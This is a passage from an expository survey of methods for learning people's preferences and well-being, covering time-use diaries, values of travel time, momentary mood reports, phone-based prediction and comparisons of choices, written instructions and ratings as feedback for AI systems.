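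There is also a mistake in the printed equations. Let vⱼ be a person's score for activity j, calculated from her characteristics. Qi and colleagues give the share of the day as

share of j = vⱼ / (v_leisure + v_work + v_sleep + v_other)

and then set all the coefficients for "other" to zero, so that the other activities can be compared with it. But if v_other is 0, this formula implies that nobody spends any time on "other", which in fact takes up 349 minutes of the average day. The formula allows every score to be multiplied by the same number, but subtracting the same number from every score changes the shares.

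Setting one score to zero is legitimate in a different formula:

share of j = exp(vⱼ) / (exp(v_leisure) + exp(v_work) + exp(v_sleep) + exp(v_other))

The coefficients in the appendix fit this second version. For a white woman with no partner and average age, education and earnings, the scores are 0.326 for leisure, 0.076 for work and 0.677 for sleep and personal care. The exponential formula converts these into a believable day of 367, 286 and 522 minutes, with 265 left for "other". The printed formula gives her 15 hours of sleep and personal care and nothing for "other". If she were married, her work score would fall by 0.236 to −0.160, and the printed formula would give her about minus nine hours of work a day.

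The researchers almost certainly estimated the exponential version and printed the wrong equation, which changes how to read their estimates but doesn't invalidate them. The coefficient of −0.236 means that, for each minute of "other", married people spend exp(−0.236), or 0.79, times as long on work as similar people without a partner.

### Changing the amount of free time

To separate tastes from constraints, researchers need something that changes people's options without changing what they like. Aguiar and colleagues used the labour market to study why American men aged 21 to 30 spent 6.1 hours a week on gaming and other recreational computing in 2014–17, up from 3.3 hours in 2004–7. The games may have improved, or the men may have been working less and had more time to fill.

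Working hours fell more in some states and industries than in others, especially during the recession that began in 2007. The researchers assumed that these differences were unrelated to local tastes for gaming. They averaged the diaries of similar men, because a single day's diary is a poor guide to a man's habits, and estimated how time spent on each activity changed with total leisure time. When leisure time rose by 1 percent, young men's recreational computing rose by about 2.5 percent, television by 1.2 percent and socialising by 0.5 percent.

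In the simple log model, all of these figures would be 1, because people divide an extra hour of leisure in the same proportions as the hours before it. In the data, computing took up 7.8 percent of young men's leisure but would take about 19 percent of an extra hour (0.078 × 2.48). A system that used only the average shares would badly underestimate how much of an unexpected afternoon off young men spend on computing.

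More leisure explained 22 percentage points of the 60 percent rise in computing time. Aguiar and colleagues attribute the other 38 points to better technology, and estimate that this improvement reduced young men's working hours by 2.2 percent. Falling prices for games and computers support the idea that the technology improved. But the method can't distinguish better games from a growing taste for games, and the researchers say they treat any shift in average tastes over time as a change in technology.

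Their approach handles Anna's contract well because it takes her total leisure as given, whether she or her employer chose it, and uses only how she divides it. It is less reliable if men who like gaming tend to end up in jobs with short or unstable hours. When the researchers compared changes over time within industries, the estimate for computing fell from 2.5 to 1.5.

They also used a natural experiment, an outside event that changes people's options much as a planned experiment would. On days with major televised sport, such as the Olympics or the football World Cup, people watched 10.8 more minutes of television, but their gaming time didn't change (the estimated difference was 0.04 minutes). The Olympic timetable doesn't depend on anyone's interest in gaming, so this is good evidence that television doesn't replace gaming from one day to the next, though it doesn't rule out slower changes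 in habits.

### Putting a price on an hour

Transport researchers have measured the value of time for decades, because governments need to know what a faster road or railway is worth. In *Transport and time use* (Jara-Diaz, 2020), the transport economist Sergio Jara-Diaz argues for splitting the value of saving travel time into two parts. One is the value of having the time free for something else, and the other depends on how pleasant or unpleasant the journey is:

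value of saving an hour of travel = value of an hour of leisure − value of the hour spent travelling

Hössinger, Aschauer and colleagues (2019), in *A joint time-assignment and expenditure-allocation model*, estimated both parts for 737 employed Austrians, who recorded their activities, trips and spending for a week. The utility function is again logarithmic, but it covers money as well as time. Suppose someone has F hours and M euros left after work and necessary activities and expenses. If the value of her week is ln F + φ ln M plus a term for work, another hour is worth 1/F and another euro is worth φ/M, so an hour of leisure is worth M / (φF) euros. They estimated φ at 0.365, so someone with €120 and 40 hours to spare would value an hour at about €8.20.

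The average value of leisure was €8.17 an hour, compared with an average wage of €12.14. The difference implies that people value the work itself, apart from the pay, at an estimated −€3.97 an hour. This method improves on time shares, which always give work a positive weight because people spend time on it.

Saving an hour of driving was worth €12.40, and saving an hour on public transport was worth €7.90. Subtracting these from the value of leisure gives −€4.23 for an hour of driving and +€0.27 for an hour on public transport. By these figures, Austrian workers disliked driving but hardly minded public transport, perhaps because they could read or look at their phones. A system that planned journeys only by speed would not account for this difference.

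These values depend on some difficult decisions. Hössinger and colleagues had to separate free activities from necessary ones, and they admit that the data can't determine which activities belong in which group. They counted sleep as necessary, while earlier work in the same tradition had counted it as free. *A Framework for Transportation and Land Use Integration* (2026) notes that several studies set minimum times for activities from outside the model, and proposes using travel time as the minimum for activities away from home and zero for those at home. The values also depend on how couples share money. When the Austrian researchers assumed that earners in a household split their free spending equally, the value of leisure rose to €9.68.

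The contract problem also applies here, because the equations assume that people choose their working hours. When Hössinger and colleagues fitted the equations to each group separately, the estimated value of leisure tended to be lower for groups with more varied working hours. This lowered the estimate for women, who more often worked part-time. The researchers suspected that women's varied hours might reflect greater time pressure from housework and child care, and recommended fitting one set of equations to the whole sample.

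In *Valuing Time in Silicon*, Yan, Liu and Yin (2025) tested whether GPT-4o's choices imply the same value of travel time as people's. They asked it to rank 13 driving routes that differed in time, cost and whether there were trucks on the road. They varied the trip's purpose, the traveller's income and other details to make 768 combinations, and collected 60 responses for each. GPT-4o's average value of travel time was similar to people's, and it changed in the same direction with purpose and income, but by less, particularly with income. A simulated traveller like this could give the right average while understating how much people's priorities change between situations.

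### What people will travel for

Travel costs can also show how much people value a destination. Suppose a family spends €60 driving to a remote lake, passing a beach that would have cost €20. If they chose well, the lake must be worth at least €40 more to them than the beach.

Hasada and Honma extended this reasoning to 2,931 holiday car trips, many with several stops, among 51 municipalities in Hokkaido, Japan. They looked for values of the municipalities that would make each trip better than the alternatives. No single set of values can do this for everyone, so they allowed some trips to fall short of the best and sorted the trips into three groups with different tastes. The estimated values had no correlation with the number of visits in the data (−0.01) and a moderate one with tourist arrivals in a separate survey (0.40). Counting visits, like counting minutes, can favour what is easy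 to reach over what people would make an effort for. The values also correlated with travel costs (0.60), partly because the method infers high values from expensive trips.

A high value still doesn't guarantee that people enjoy the trip. Uğurel and Yabe (2026), in *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior*, point out that temptation and habit affect what people choose, and propose that a system should sometimes recommend nothing. Under one rule, the system suggests an outing only if the enjoyment is likely enough to outweigh the burden of getting there; under the other, only if the expected loss compared with the person's best alternative is small. They tested the rules on simulated travellers because nobody can observe what would have happened to real ones without the recommendation.

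### Learning from the order of events

Totals for the day discard the order in which things happened. Inverse reinforcement learning makes use of it. The analyst describes the day as a series of situations, s, such as nine in the evening at home with the dishes unwashed, and lists the actions, a, that are possible in each. The method then looks for a reward function, r(s, a), under which people's actions would have been good ones, taking later consequences into account. A common version assumes that the probability of an action is proportional to exp(Q(s, a)), where

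Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + expected value of the situation that follows

Suppose Maria always washes up before she watches television. The log model would represent her fifteen minutes at the sink as a mild taste for washing up. A sequence model could assign washing up a negative reward, which she accepts because she prefers to relax in a tidy house. Such a model could in principle separate the value of doing something from the value of its results, as Pollak and Wachter's version of the household model requires.

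But other explanations fit the same evenings. Maria might find washing up soothing after dinner, or her husband might complain if she left it. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell showed in 2000 that a reward of zero everywhere is consistent with any behaviour, since every action is then equally good. Analysts therefore have to add assumptions about which rewards are plausible. They also have to know which actions were possible. An analyst who doesn't know that Maria had no lift to choir practice will infer that she preferred to stay at home.

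### Average tastes or tastes in context?

The methods differ in how close they come to detecting a ranking that reverses with the situation.

| Method | What changes | What it can recover |
|---|---|---|
| Shares of the day, including XChoice | Who the person is | Average tastes of a group, mixed with its constraints |
| Leisure demand | The amount of free time | How a group's use of leisure depends on how much it has |
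| Televised sport | What is on television | The average response to one change in the options |
| Values of leisure and travel time | Wages, spending, fares and journey times | Average prices of time, by type of travel |
| Holiday trips | Travel costs | Average tastes for each group of trips |
| Inverse reinforcement learning | The situation during the day | Context-dependent tastes, if the data record the relevant situations and options |

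The leisure-demand estimates provide the clearest evidence of context dependence, because they show that young men use an extra hour differently when they already have plenty of free time. But they describe groups rather than individuals, and the only context they cover is the amount of leisure. The Hokkaido method might also capture changes in one person's preferences, because it assigns each trip, rather than each driver, to a group. The same driver could be in the lake group in June and the city group in December, but showing whether this happens would require data on the same drivers over several trips.

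Adding the day of the week to the equations in XChoice would not separate preferences from obligations, because the estimates would show a strong taste for work on Mondays, when most people have no choice about working. Inverse reinforcement learning has the same difficulty with ATUS data. These data also cover only one day per person, so the analyst has to assume that similar people share a reward function.

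A better test would follow people whose free time changes for reasons outside their control, such as nurses whose shifts are assigned at random. Each participant would keep a diary for several weeks, noting what else they could have done. Suppose a nurse phones friends on free afternoons but watches television after late shifts, when she could have done either each time. Her choices would show that her preference between the two reverses, which the average time she spends on each could not show.

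## Can momentary reports train a system that adapts to the situation?

Instead of analysing weeks of diaries afterwards, an app could learn from Maria's reports as they arrive and suggest how she might spend her evenings. It would repeat six steps:

1. Prompt: Maria's phone asks her a question at 9:05 p.m., either because the app picked that time at random or because of an event, such as her arriving home.
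2. Label: She gives her happiness as 3. This answer is the label, the value the model has to learn to predict.
3. Context features: The app stores the data it had just before the prompt. It is Tuesday evening, her phone has been at home for half an hour, and her calendar shows a late shift.
4. Model: The app updates its estimates of how happy Maria is during each activity in each kind of situation.
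5. Action: After her next late shift, the app shows her the suggestion with the highest estimate, or nothing if all the estimates are low.
6. New report: The app asks again later, and her answer becomes another label.

The question in the prompt determines what the app can learn. If it asks her to rate her happiness, no model will learn from those ratings what she would rather be doing.

Context features are limited to what a phone can detect. Pejovic and colleagues describe an early tool that could detect when a phone switched mobile masts, but not when its owner arrived at work. Newer software can combine speed and movement data to estimate whether someone is walking or driving, but it still wouldn't show that Maria's mother is ill.

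The loop can also preserve mistakes. If the app's initial estimate for choir practice is too low, the app may never suggest it, and so never collect the reports that would correct the estimate.

### Learning from a few reports

A person who gets six prompts a day for two weeks and answers four-fifths of them gives about 67 reports. Sixteen activities and five kinds of situation make 80 combinations, so many would have no reports. A personal model therefore has to be trained partly on other people's data.

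The usual way to do this is called shrinkage, because it pulls each person's average towards the population's:

estimate = B × personal average + (1 − B) × population average

B = between-person variance / (between-person variance + within-person variance / n)

Here n is the number of reports from the person. Between-person variance measures how much people's true averages differ, and within-person variance measures how much one person's ratings change from one occasion to the next.

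Suppose Maria has rated her happiness four times while phoning a friend, with an average of 5.5. The population average is 4.0, the within-person variance is 2.0 and the between-person variance is 0.5. The weight on her own average is then B = 0.5 / (0.5 + 2.0/4) = 0.5, and the estimate is 0.5 × 5.5 + 0.5 × 4.0 = 4.75. With 16 reports and the same average, B would be 0.8 and the estimate 5.2.

The more people differ from one another, the less the app should borrow from other people's reports. In those invented numbers, a fifth of the total variance is between people. In a large European study, the share was 44 percent for momentary stress (van der Linden, Burychka and colleagues, 2026, *Forecasting stress transitions using ecological momentary assessment data and machine learning*). With that share, four reports would get a weight of 0.76, and Maria's estimate would be 5.14.

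Shrinkage, which pulls each person's estimates toward the group average, reduces the average error across many people but makes the estimates worse for some unusual people. Someone who hates parties will get party invitations from the app until she has reported several bad evenings. Shrinkage also assumes that a person's reports about calls are a fair sample of her calls, which they aren't if she ignores the app's prompts whenever a call is going well.

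### What people would let their apps do

Privacy provides one of the clearest tests of this kind of learning. A person may be happy for a map app to read her location while she is using it, but not while it runs in the background. Her ranking of "allow" and "refuse" then reverses with the situation, so her preference is context-dependent in the strict sense.

Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues (2017), in *The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions*, studied 131 people who used a modified version of Android for at least 20 days. Apps on each person's phone requested sensitive data about once every six seconds. Roughly once a day, the phone picked a request that had just occurred and asked whether the person would have allowed it. The researchers collected 4,224 answers, and 60 percent were refusals.

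They trained a classifier, a model that sorts cases into categories, to predict these answers. Its features included the type of data, the time of day and whether the app was visible. Other features were how often the person had refused similar requests, counted separately by whether the app was visible and by which app was on the screen. Including the app's name did not help.

The main baseline was Android's policy at the time, which was to ask the user the first time an app requested a type of data and then apply that answer permanently. The table gives median accuracy. "Varied" means people who refused between 10 and 90 percent of requests, and "consistent" means everyone else.

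| Method | Everyone | Varied (47%) | Consistent (53%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow everything | 25% | 44% | 6% |
| Repeat the person's first answer | 85% | 64% | 93% |
| Classifier, no answers from this person | 67% | 56% | 86% |
| Classifier, after 12 answers from this person | 97% | about 80% | nearly 100% |

Other people's answers alone predicted a person's answers poorly, and adding a dozen of the person's own made the predictions much more accurate. But the 97 percent is a median, and slightly more than half of the participants gave nearly the same answer every time. For people whose preferences depended on context, accuracy was only about 80 percent (calculated from the researchers' reported 43 percent reduction in errors for this group). Always guessing "refuse" would also be 80 percent accurate for someone who refuses four requests in five, so the comparison with Android's policy doesn't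 show how much the classifier had learned about context.

The evidence that context mattered is better. Whether the app was visible made a significant difference for people whose answers varied. In a separate test, also giving the classifier past answers from similar circumstances raised its accuracy for these people from 69 to 75 percent.

The answers had no consequences, because refusing didn't block the data. Someone who said no to a weather app might have changed her mind if the forecast had disappeared. Still, the labels recorded what people wanted to happen, which a mood rating doesn't.

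Acting on a prediction also requires judging how bad each kind of mistake is. If the phone wrongly refuses a request, the person can allow it later, but she can't take back data that an app has already received. If she considers wrongly allowing a request three times as bad as wrongly refusing one, the phone should allow a request only when the probability that she would agree is above 75 percent.

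### Beating a person's own average

Predictions of mood need a similar check. If Ruth is usually cheerful and Tom is usually gloomy, a model can look accurate just by telling them apart, even if it can't tell Ruth's good days from her bad ones. A system that adapts to situations has to predict how each person's mood varies.

DeMasi, Kording and Recht (2017), in *Meaningless comparisons lead to false optimism in medical machine learning*, proposed a measure called user lift, which is the error from always guessing a person's usual state minus the model's error. It is positive only if the model has a lower error than that guess. They calculated it for models that predicted daily happiness and stress from phone location, using data on 46 people from two American universities. For happiness, always guessing the person's usual state was wrong on 16.5 percent of days, while the model was wrong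 on 18.7 percent. For stress, the models cut the error from 25.2 to 23.4 percent in one dataset and from 29.2 to 29.1 percent in the other. None of the improvements was statistically significant.

The same models did much better than a baseline that made the same guess for everyone. DeMasi and colleagues reviewed similar research and found that about 77 percent of studies didn't report a personal baseline, so readers couldn't tell whether those models had learned anything beyond differences between people.

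Recent mood is another useful baseline besides a person's usual state. *Mobile Phone-Based Unobtrusive Ecological Momentary Assessment of Day-to-Day Mood* compares its models with a rule that predicts today's mood from the previous two days. This comparison fairly tests whether phone data improve predictions for someone who already reports her mood every day.

### Predicting feelings from phones and watches

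Recent studies have far more data, but models still predict momentary feelings from sensor data only slightly better than chance. For *EmoPhone*, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) collected 53,139 reports from 282 students at a Korean university between 2020 and 2022. The students wore Fitbits, let an app record their Android phone use, and answered about seven prompts a day for around four weeks. The models predicted whether each rating would be high or low relative to the training data's median. They used only sensor data from before the prompt, and none of the student's earlier reports.

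The table shows the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the model correctly identifies the high rating when given one high and one low rating. Guessing gives 0.5.

| What the model predicts | Same students, later | New students, same year | Another year's study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stress | 0.627 | 0.554 | 0.525 |
| Arousal (how alert or calm) | 0.609 | 0.584 | 0.564 |
| Valence (how pleasant) | 0.601 | 0.576 | 0.541 |
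| Task disturbance | 0.555 | 0.558 | 0.537 |
| Average | 0.598 | 0.568 | 0.542 |

These results come from the best of many models, so they are probably a little too high. The last column reflects several difficulties at once, because the yearly studies differed in their phones and questionnaires as well as their students. For students already in the data, anger was the easiest feeling to predict (0.673) and feeling depressed the hardest (0.548).

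Regret may be more useful for learning preferences, because it is closer to what people endorse. *Before You Scroll Again* (2026) tested whether a phone could predict which social media sessions people would regret. The AUC for new people was 0.536, and a short period of learning about the individual raised it by 0.10 to 0.17. Adding smartwatch data improved predictions for new people by only 0.019, which is small compared with the differences between participants. The added data moved one participant above the researchers' threshold for practical use and another below it. The participant who gained most had only 15 sessions in the test, so that gain could easily be luck.

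A person's earlier reports predict their feelings better than sensor data does. Van der Linden and colleagues used reports from 1,958 people in eight European countries who received five prompts a day for two weeks. They counted stress as elevated when it was above the person's own median for the past seven days. Their models forecast whether someone whose stress wasn't elevated would have elevated stress at the next prompt, usually a few hours later. For people whose data wasn't used in training, the AUC was 0.70. Answers to the stress question alone predicted this as well as the whole questionnaire did. Models trained in one country also mostly worked in others, which supports using other people's data to help predict an individual's stress.

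However, the most closely analysed model was right 74 percent of the time, while always guessing "no rise" in stress was right 81 percent of the time. Accuracy is the wrong measure here, because always guessing "no rise" would never help anyone, but the model's errors still matter. In 1,000 forecasts, stress would rise about 190 times. The model would correctly predict about 72 of those rises and raise about 140 false alarms. That many false alarms may be acceptable if each one triggers a suggested breathing exercise, but not if it triggers a call from a counsellor.

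Using each person's own median removes differences in how stressed people usually are, but not differences in how often their stress rises. One of the most influential features was how often the person's stress had been elevated in the past two days, so some of the 0.70 may come from recognising people whose stress rises often. Van der Linden and colleagues compared their models with constant and random guesses. A baseline using each person's rate of past rises would have been harder to beat.

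### Do language models help?

*A Comparative Study of Traditional Machine Learning, Deep Learning* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) used a week of phone data from 215 American students to forecast how severe their symptoms of anxiety and depression would be the following week. Language models generally did worse than smaller models trained for the task. The best model scored 0.58 on a scale where 1 is perfect and all four levels of severity count equally. The language models tested, Qwen3 and GPT-4.1, are now old, and newer ones might do better.

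Including the student's identity in the input to some of the models raised their scores by more than 0.3. We would expect this if the models mainly learned each student's usual level, so the most informative comparison would again be with a baseline that guesses that level.

*PULSE* (Wang, Nepal and colleagues, 2026) let a language model choose which phone records to look at, compare them with the person's normal behaviour and retrieve similar past cases, instead of giving it a fixed summary. The researchers tested this on 4,112 reports from 50 cancer survivors. The model had to predict whether a person wanted to change how they were feeling, and whether they were available for some kind of support. Scores average the accuracy for "yes" answers and the accuracy for "no" answers, so guessing gives 0.5.

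| | Phone data only | Phone data and a short diary entry |
|---|---|---|
| Wants to change her feelings | 0.651 | 0.743 |
| Available for support | 0.713 | 0.722 |

A few words from the person helped a lot in predicting what she wanted but hardly helped in predicting whether she was free. This makes sense, because a phone can detect that people are driving or in a meeting more easily than it can detect what they want. The result suggests that sensors can't yet replace asking people what they want.

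Some people probably want to change their feelings much more often than others, so guessing each person's usual answer might also score well above 0.5. The researchers could test the model only at moments when people had completed a report, although they designed the version without a diary for moments when people hadn't.

### Scoring the activities in a national survey

Someone planning a new bus route has no phone data on how passengers feel, but may have a simulation of how they spend their day. In *A Methodology for Evaluating Wellbeing Implications of Activity-Travel Engagement*, Batur, Khoeini and colleagues used the ATUS well-being module to build a model that scores the activities in such a simulation.

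The model assumes that each activity has a hidden well-being score, z, which affects all six of the module's ratings:

rating = λz + error

z = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + β₃x₃ + … + error

Each rating has its own λ. The x's are features of the person and the activity, such as age, income, purpose, company, time of day and duration. Batur and colleagues fitted separate models for activities at home, activities elsewhere and travel, using 34,357 activities from 2010, 2012 and 2013. Work outside the home lowered the score and religious activities raised it. Eating out raised it only when the person had company, a small example of an activity's value depending on the situation.

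For activities at home, λ was −1.23 for stress but only 0.25 for meaning, the module's closest measure of endorsement. A high score therefore mostly indicates low stress and depends little on meaning.

The researchers tested the model on the 2021 module, which they had not used for training. They added up the predicted scores for each person's day. The totals averaged 8.50 for people who said the day had been worse than usual, 9.22 for those who said it was typical, and 10.34 for those who said it was better. The groups are in the right order, but this doesn't show how well the model predicts any particular activity. The researchers also kept only one of each respondent's three rated activities, so the model can't learn how the same person's ratings differ between activities.

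Another problem is that the daily total adds one score per activity, so unlike the duration-weighted sum, it changes when someone splits an activity in two. An evening at home that scores 0.6 as one activity would score about 1.2 as two. People who stayed at home all day in 2021 averaged a total of 5.38, compared with 9.44 for everyone, and some of that gap may be because they listed fewer activities. A system that tried to maximise this total could raise it by breaking Maria's evening into short pieces.

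### Choosing when to ask

An app that learns from reports can also choose its prompts to learn faster. In adaptive prompting, it asks when its estimate is most uncertain. The shrinkage example shows why this saves questions. Under the same assumptions, the remaining variance of an estimate is

1 / (1 / between-person variance + n / within-person variance)

This is 0.50 before Maria makes any reports. Her first report lowers it to 0.40, but her fifth lowers it only from 0.25 to 0.22. The app therefore learns more from one question about an unfamiliar situation than from another question about phoning friends.

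The app should interrupt someone for another report only if the answer could change what it does, not just because an estimate is uncertain. For example, if the estimate for phoning a friend is 4.75 and the best alternative is around 2, another report is unlikely to change the suggestion.

For some people, asking doesn't help. After 12 prompts, Wijesekera and colleagues' classifier made no uncertain predictions for 92 percent of participants, and its median accuracy for them was 98 percent. For the other ten people, about 18 percent of predictions were uncertain, and median accuracy was 60 percent. With an app requesting data every 15 seconds, asking them about each uncertain case would mean a prompt about every minute and a half. These people may have answered at random, or for reasons the phone couldn't detect. The researchers recommend asking them less often and accepting more mistakes.

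Moments when the system is uncertain also tend to be unusual ones, such as a first date or a hospital visit, when a question may be least welcome. Bad moments to interrupt are hard to predict too. Kayongo and colleagues' scheduler, which is designed to avoid interrupting students while they study, detected only 45 percent of their study periods.

Adaptive prompting also produces a biased sample. If the app asks Maria about every late shift but only one free evening in four, her average answer will make her seem less happy than she is. Weighting the answers, as in Tom's example, is easier here because the app sets the chance of sending each prompt and can record it. That chance must never be zero, and weighting by it doesn't correct for the prompts Maria ignores.

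### Predicting a feeling and changing it

A model that predicts how Maria will feel doesn't necessarily show what would make her feel better. In the earlier example, phoning a friend was worth 6 to her on a free afternoon and 2 after a long shift, while watching television was worth 4 and 3 respectively. Suppose these are her happiness ratings, and an app observes ten occasions of each kind without making any suggestions.

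| | Phoning a friend | Watching television |
|---|---|---|
| Free afternoons: happiness | 6 | 4 |
| Free afternoons: times she did it | 9 | 1 |
| After a long shift: happiness | 2 | 3 |
| After a long shift: times she did it | 1 | 9 |
| Average happiness in her reports | 5.6 | 3.1 |
| Average if a coin toss had decided | 4.0 | 3.5 |

Her reports make phoning look 2.5 points better, but most of that difference comes from her phoning friends when she is rested. If the app has no record of her shifts, it will suggest a call on evenings when one would make her less happy.

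Adding her shifts to the data would help, but the app has recorded only one call after a long shift. Maria may have made it because her friend had just had a baby, which no calendar would show. People's choices may always have unrecorded reasons like this. If the app picks its suggestions at random, they don't depend on how tired she is or on her friend's news, so comparing her reports after the two suggestions shows what difference the suggestion made. Maria may ignore it, so this measures the effect of suggesting a call rather than of the call itself, and the effect of the suggestion is what the app needs to estimate.

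A micro-randomised trial randomises each participant's treatment repeatedly. According to Wang and colleagues, Klasnja and colleagues developed the method to test the separate parts of apps that adapt their support to the moment. Suppose Maria's app sends her a suggestion on randomly chosen evenings. The trial might show that suggestions improve her mood after a bad day but worsen it after a good one, perhaps because they interrupt something she is already enjoying. Sending them every evening would then do some harm, which a model that only predicted her mood would not reveal.

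Van der Linden and colleagues describe a system that combined people's momentary reports with physiological measurements and offered support when the resulting stress score passed a threshold set for each person. Its developers judged its feasibility by how well it worked technically, how closely participants kept to it and what it was like to use. These measures can't show whether the support reduced anyone's stress.

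An app could use mood or stress reports as rewards and learn to choose actions that have been followed by better ratings. One suitable design is a contextual bandit, a program that chooses an action for the current situation, records the reward and sometimes tries an option with an uncertain reward to learn more about it.

A fall in stress after a suggestion is weak evidence that the suggestion worked, because people tend to open a stress app when they feel unusually bad, and many would feel better half an hour later anyway. A bandit algorithm can account for this if it compares suggestions with one another and with no suggestion, chooses partly at random, and records the probability of each choice. It usually explores less as its estimates become more certain, so designers who want to keep measuring effects should give every acceptable option a minimum chance, such as 10 percent.

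Wang and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that found small average benefits for mental health from adapting support to the moment, with large differences between studies and concerns about bias. They also point out that predicting when someone wants help doesn't show that offering it then will do any good.

Even a well-designed trial measures only the outcome its designers chose. If the reward is Maria's mood an hour later, the app will learn never to suggest helping with homework, however worthwhile she thinks it is. The app could ask the next day whether she was glad she followed the suggestion, and use that answer as well.

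Learning such effects for one person takes a long time. With the within-person variance of 2.0 used above, Maria would need about 16 randomly chosen evenings with each suggestion to estimate the difference between them with a standard error of half a point. If she works two long shifts a week, comparing just phoning and television after work would take 16 weeks. The app would have to combine her results with those of other nurses, as it did with her ratings.

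## How do these reports compare with choices, instructions and later judgements as feedback?

An app that plans Maria's evenings could learn her preferences without asking how she feels at the time. It could record which suggestions she accepts, read an instruction she has written, or ask the next day whether she was glad she went out. The table compares these signals with ratings in the moment.

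| Signal | What it measures | When it misleads | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks and choices | What she picks from the options in front of her | When habit or temptation drives the choice, or the best option is missing | Almost nothing for clicks, a little effort for deliberate choices |
| Written instructions | What she believes she wants and can put into words | When her words are vague or she forgets a situation | A few minutes, and more whenever her life changes |
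| Ratings in the moment | How something feels or seems during it or just after | When the consequences come later, or flattery raises the rating | An interruption for every answer |
| Later judgements | Whether she endorses it once she knows how it turned out | When memory, luck or embarrassment colours the answer | A delay, and a record of what she is judging |

### Two choices or a written prompt

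In *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026), Ellis and Huang compared choices with written instructions in an online experiment with 267 adults in the United States. Participants first chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, such as a guaranteed sum of money or an 80 percent chance of a larger one. They then wrote a prompt telling an AI system how to choose for them, and made 13 more similar choices. The researchers gave one copy of Claude Opus 4.5 a participant's first 13 choices and another copy the participant's prompt, and had both predict the later choices. Participants could win money on the model's picks, so they had a reason to write a good prompt.

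The model predicted 74 percent of the later choices correctly when given the participant's 13 earlier choices, 71 percent when given the prompt, and 65 percent with no information about the participant. Two informative choices were enough to match the prompt. Two easy choices, in which one lottery was plainly better, raised accuracy only to 68 percent, presumably because nearly everyone answers them the same way.

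The participants' prompts did worse mainly because people left things out. When Claude wrote a prompt from a participant's first 13 choices, accuracy rose to 73 percent. Claude's prompts averaged 1,546 characters, compared with 239 for the participants' own.

These results don't show that an app could learn how Maria likes to spend her evenings from two choices. The experiment covered only one narrow kind of decision, involving lotteries, which don't change with the day or time. It also scored both signals by how well they predicted further choices, so a mistake that a participant made repeatedly counted as a preference.

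Results also differed widely between participants. Choices worked better for 46 percent, the prompt for 28 percent, and the two tied for the rest. Participants had to pick which one the model should use for them. Among those without a tie, 56 percent picked the more accurate one, which is statistically indistinguishable from guessing. An app would therefore do better to test both signals on held-out choices than to ask the user which one to trust.

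One big advantage of instructions is that they can cover situations the app has never observed. A user can write "After a late shift, don't suggest anything that means leaving the house" in one sentence, but the app would need to observe choices after many late shifts to learn the same rule. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale analysed 1,500 people's written instructions for an AI system. People often distinguished between what it should do by default and what it should do only on request, which a simple choice between two answers can't express.

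But people use the same words for different things. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49 percent. Some people meant claims with sources, some meant expert opinion, and some wanted unpopular views included. When two people independently coded a sample of the instructions, their agreement was only 0.49, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Instructions and choices can also conflict. When models had both and the two led to different predictions, Claude followed the written prompt 67 percent of the time and GPT-5.4 did so 49 percent of the time. Unless designers decide which signal takes priority, the outcome will depend on the model they use.

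### Stated priorities and actual ratings

PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023, lets researchers compare what people say they want from an AI system with the answers they rate highly. Participants first rated the importance of qualities such as factuality, creativity and safety. They then held several conversations, each beginning with up to four language models answering the same message, and rated every answer from 1 to 100. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed 29,347 of these ratings from 1,396 people.

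The strongest influence found on ratings was the length of the answer, which the survey had never asked about. People rated an answer 5.6 points higher on average when it was one standard deviation longer, with the message, the model and other features held constant. Refusals and disclaimers lowered ratings by about two points.

How well people's stated priorities matched their ratings depended on how the researchers measured each quality. They first used features of the text, such as the density of numbers and names as a stand-in for factuality. People who said a quality mattered more to them gave its stand-in only 0.09 points more weight, a difference indistinguishable from zero. The researchers then scored each model by how factual, creative or safe other participants had found it. With that measure, the difference was 0.93 points and clearly distinguishable from zero. The stated priorities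 were therefore informative, but more about impressions of quality than about text features a program can easily count.

Specific requests better predicted how people responded to length. People who had asked for shorter answers in other conversations gave length less weight in their ratings, even when the researchers counted only earlier conversations. An instruction such as "nothing longer than half an hour on weeknights" is probably better for an app than a slider marked "relaxation".

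The analysis also found context effects that people shared. Length counted for more when someone had written a long message or was discussing a controversial topic. Individual differences were much harder to estimate. The researchers split each person's conversations into two random halves, estimated from each half how much weight the person gave to each feature, and correlated the two sets of estimates. The average correlation was 0.021, so the estimates from one half barely predicted those from the other.

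The main statistical model found stable differences between people, so the low correlations don't show that everyone wants the same thing. The differences were large for length: someone one standard deviation below the average gave it about a quarter of the usual weight. A method with fewer assumptions was too imprecise to confirm this. Simulations with differences of that size produced correlations just as low (0.044 for length), because most people had only about six conversations. By the earlier formula for averaging repeated reports, a person would need roughly 65 conversations before the estimate of their weight on length reached a reliability of 0.5.

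Personal information therefore hardly improved predictions. A model trained on everyone's ratings ordered 65.8 percent of answer pairs correctly. The most useful personal information raised this by 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of the whole group raised it by 1.11. *PRISM-X* (2026), which Chen and colleagues also describe, recruited 530 of the same people two years later and found only marginal gains from training a model on one person's preferences. From short histories, an app will probably learn more about what people in general want after a late shift than about how Maria differs from them.

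### Surveys inside the app

Social media companies have much longer histories, but mostly of behaviour. Their feeds usually use engagement-based ranking, which first shows the posts a user is most likely to click, like, share or linger on. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) tested whether people want the posts this ranking selects.

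In February 2023, researchers recruited 806 Twitter users. They collected the first ten tweets in each user's engagement-based feed and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Each user then saw all of these tweets in random order and said, for each one, whether they wanted to see tweets like it. Users preferred the algorithm's tweets by only 0.06 standard deviations, and for political tweets they preferred the recent ones by 0.18. Yet Twitter's own experiments had shown that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site. Mood ratings would not have shown which tweets users preferred, because the algorithm's tweets made readers both angrier and happier.

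The researchers then re-ranked each user's tweets by what the user said they wanted. The new feed was less angry and less partisan, mostly because it dropped tweets from the other political side. The share of political tweets attacking the other side stayed about the same. The test shows that satisfying stated preferences can narrow what people see, but it had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, so it can't show what a platform could achieve with its full supply.

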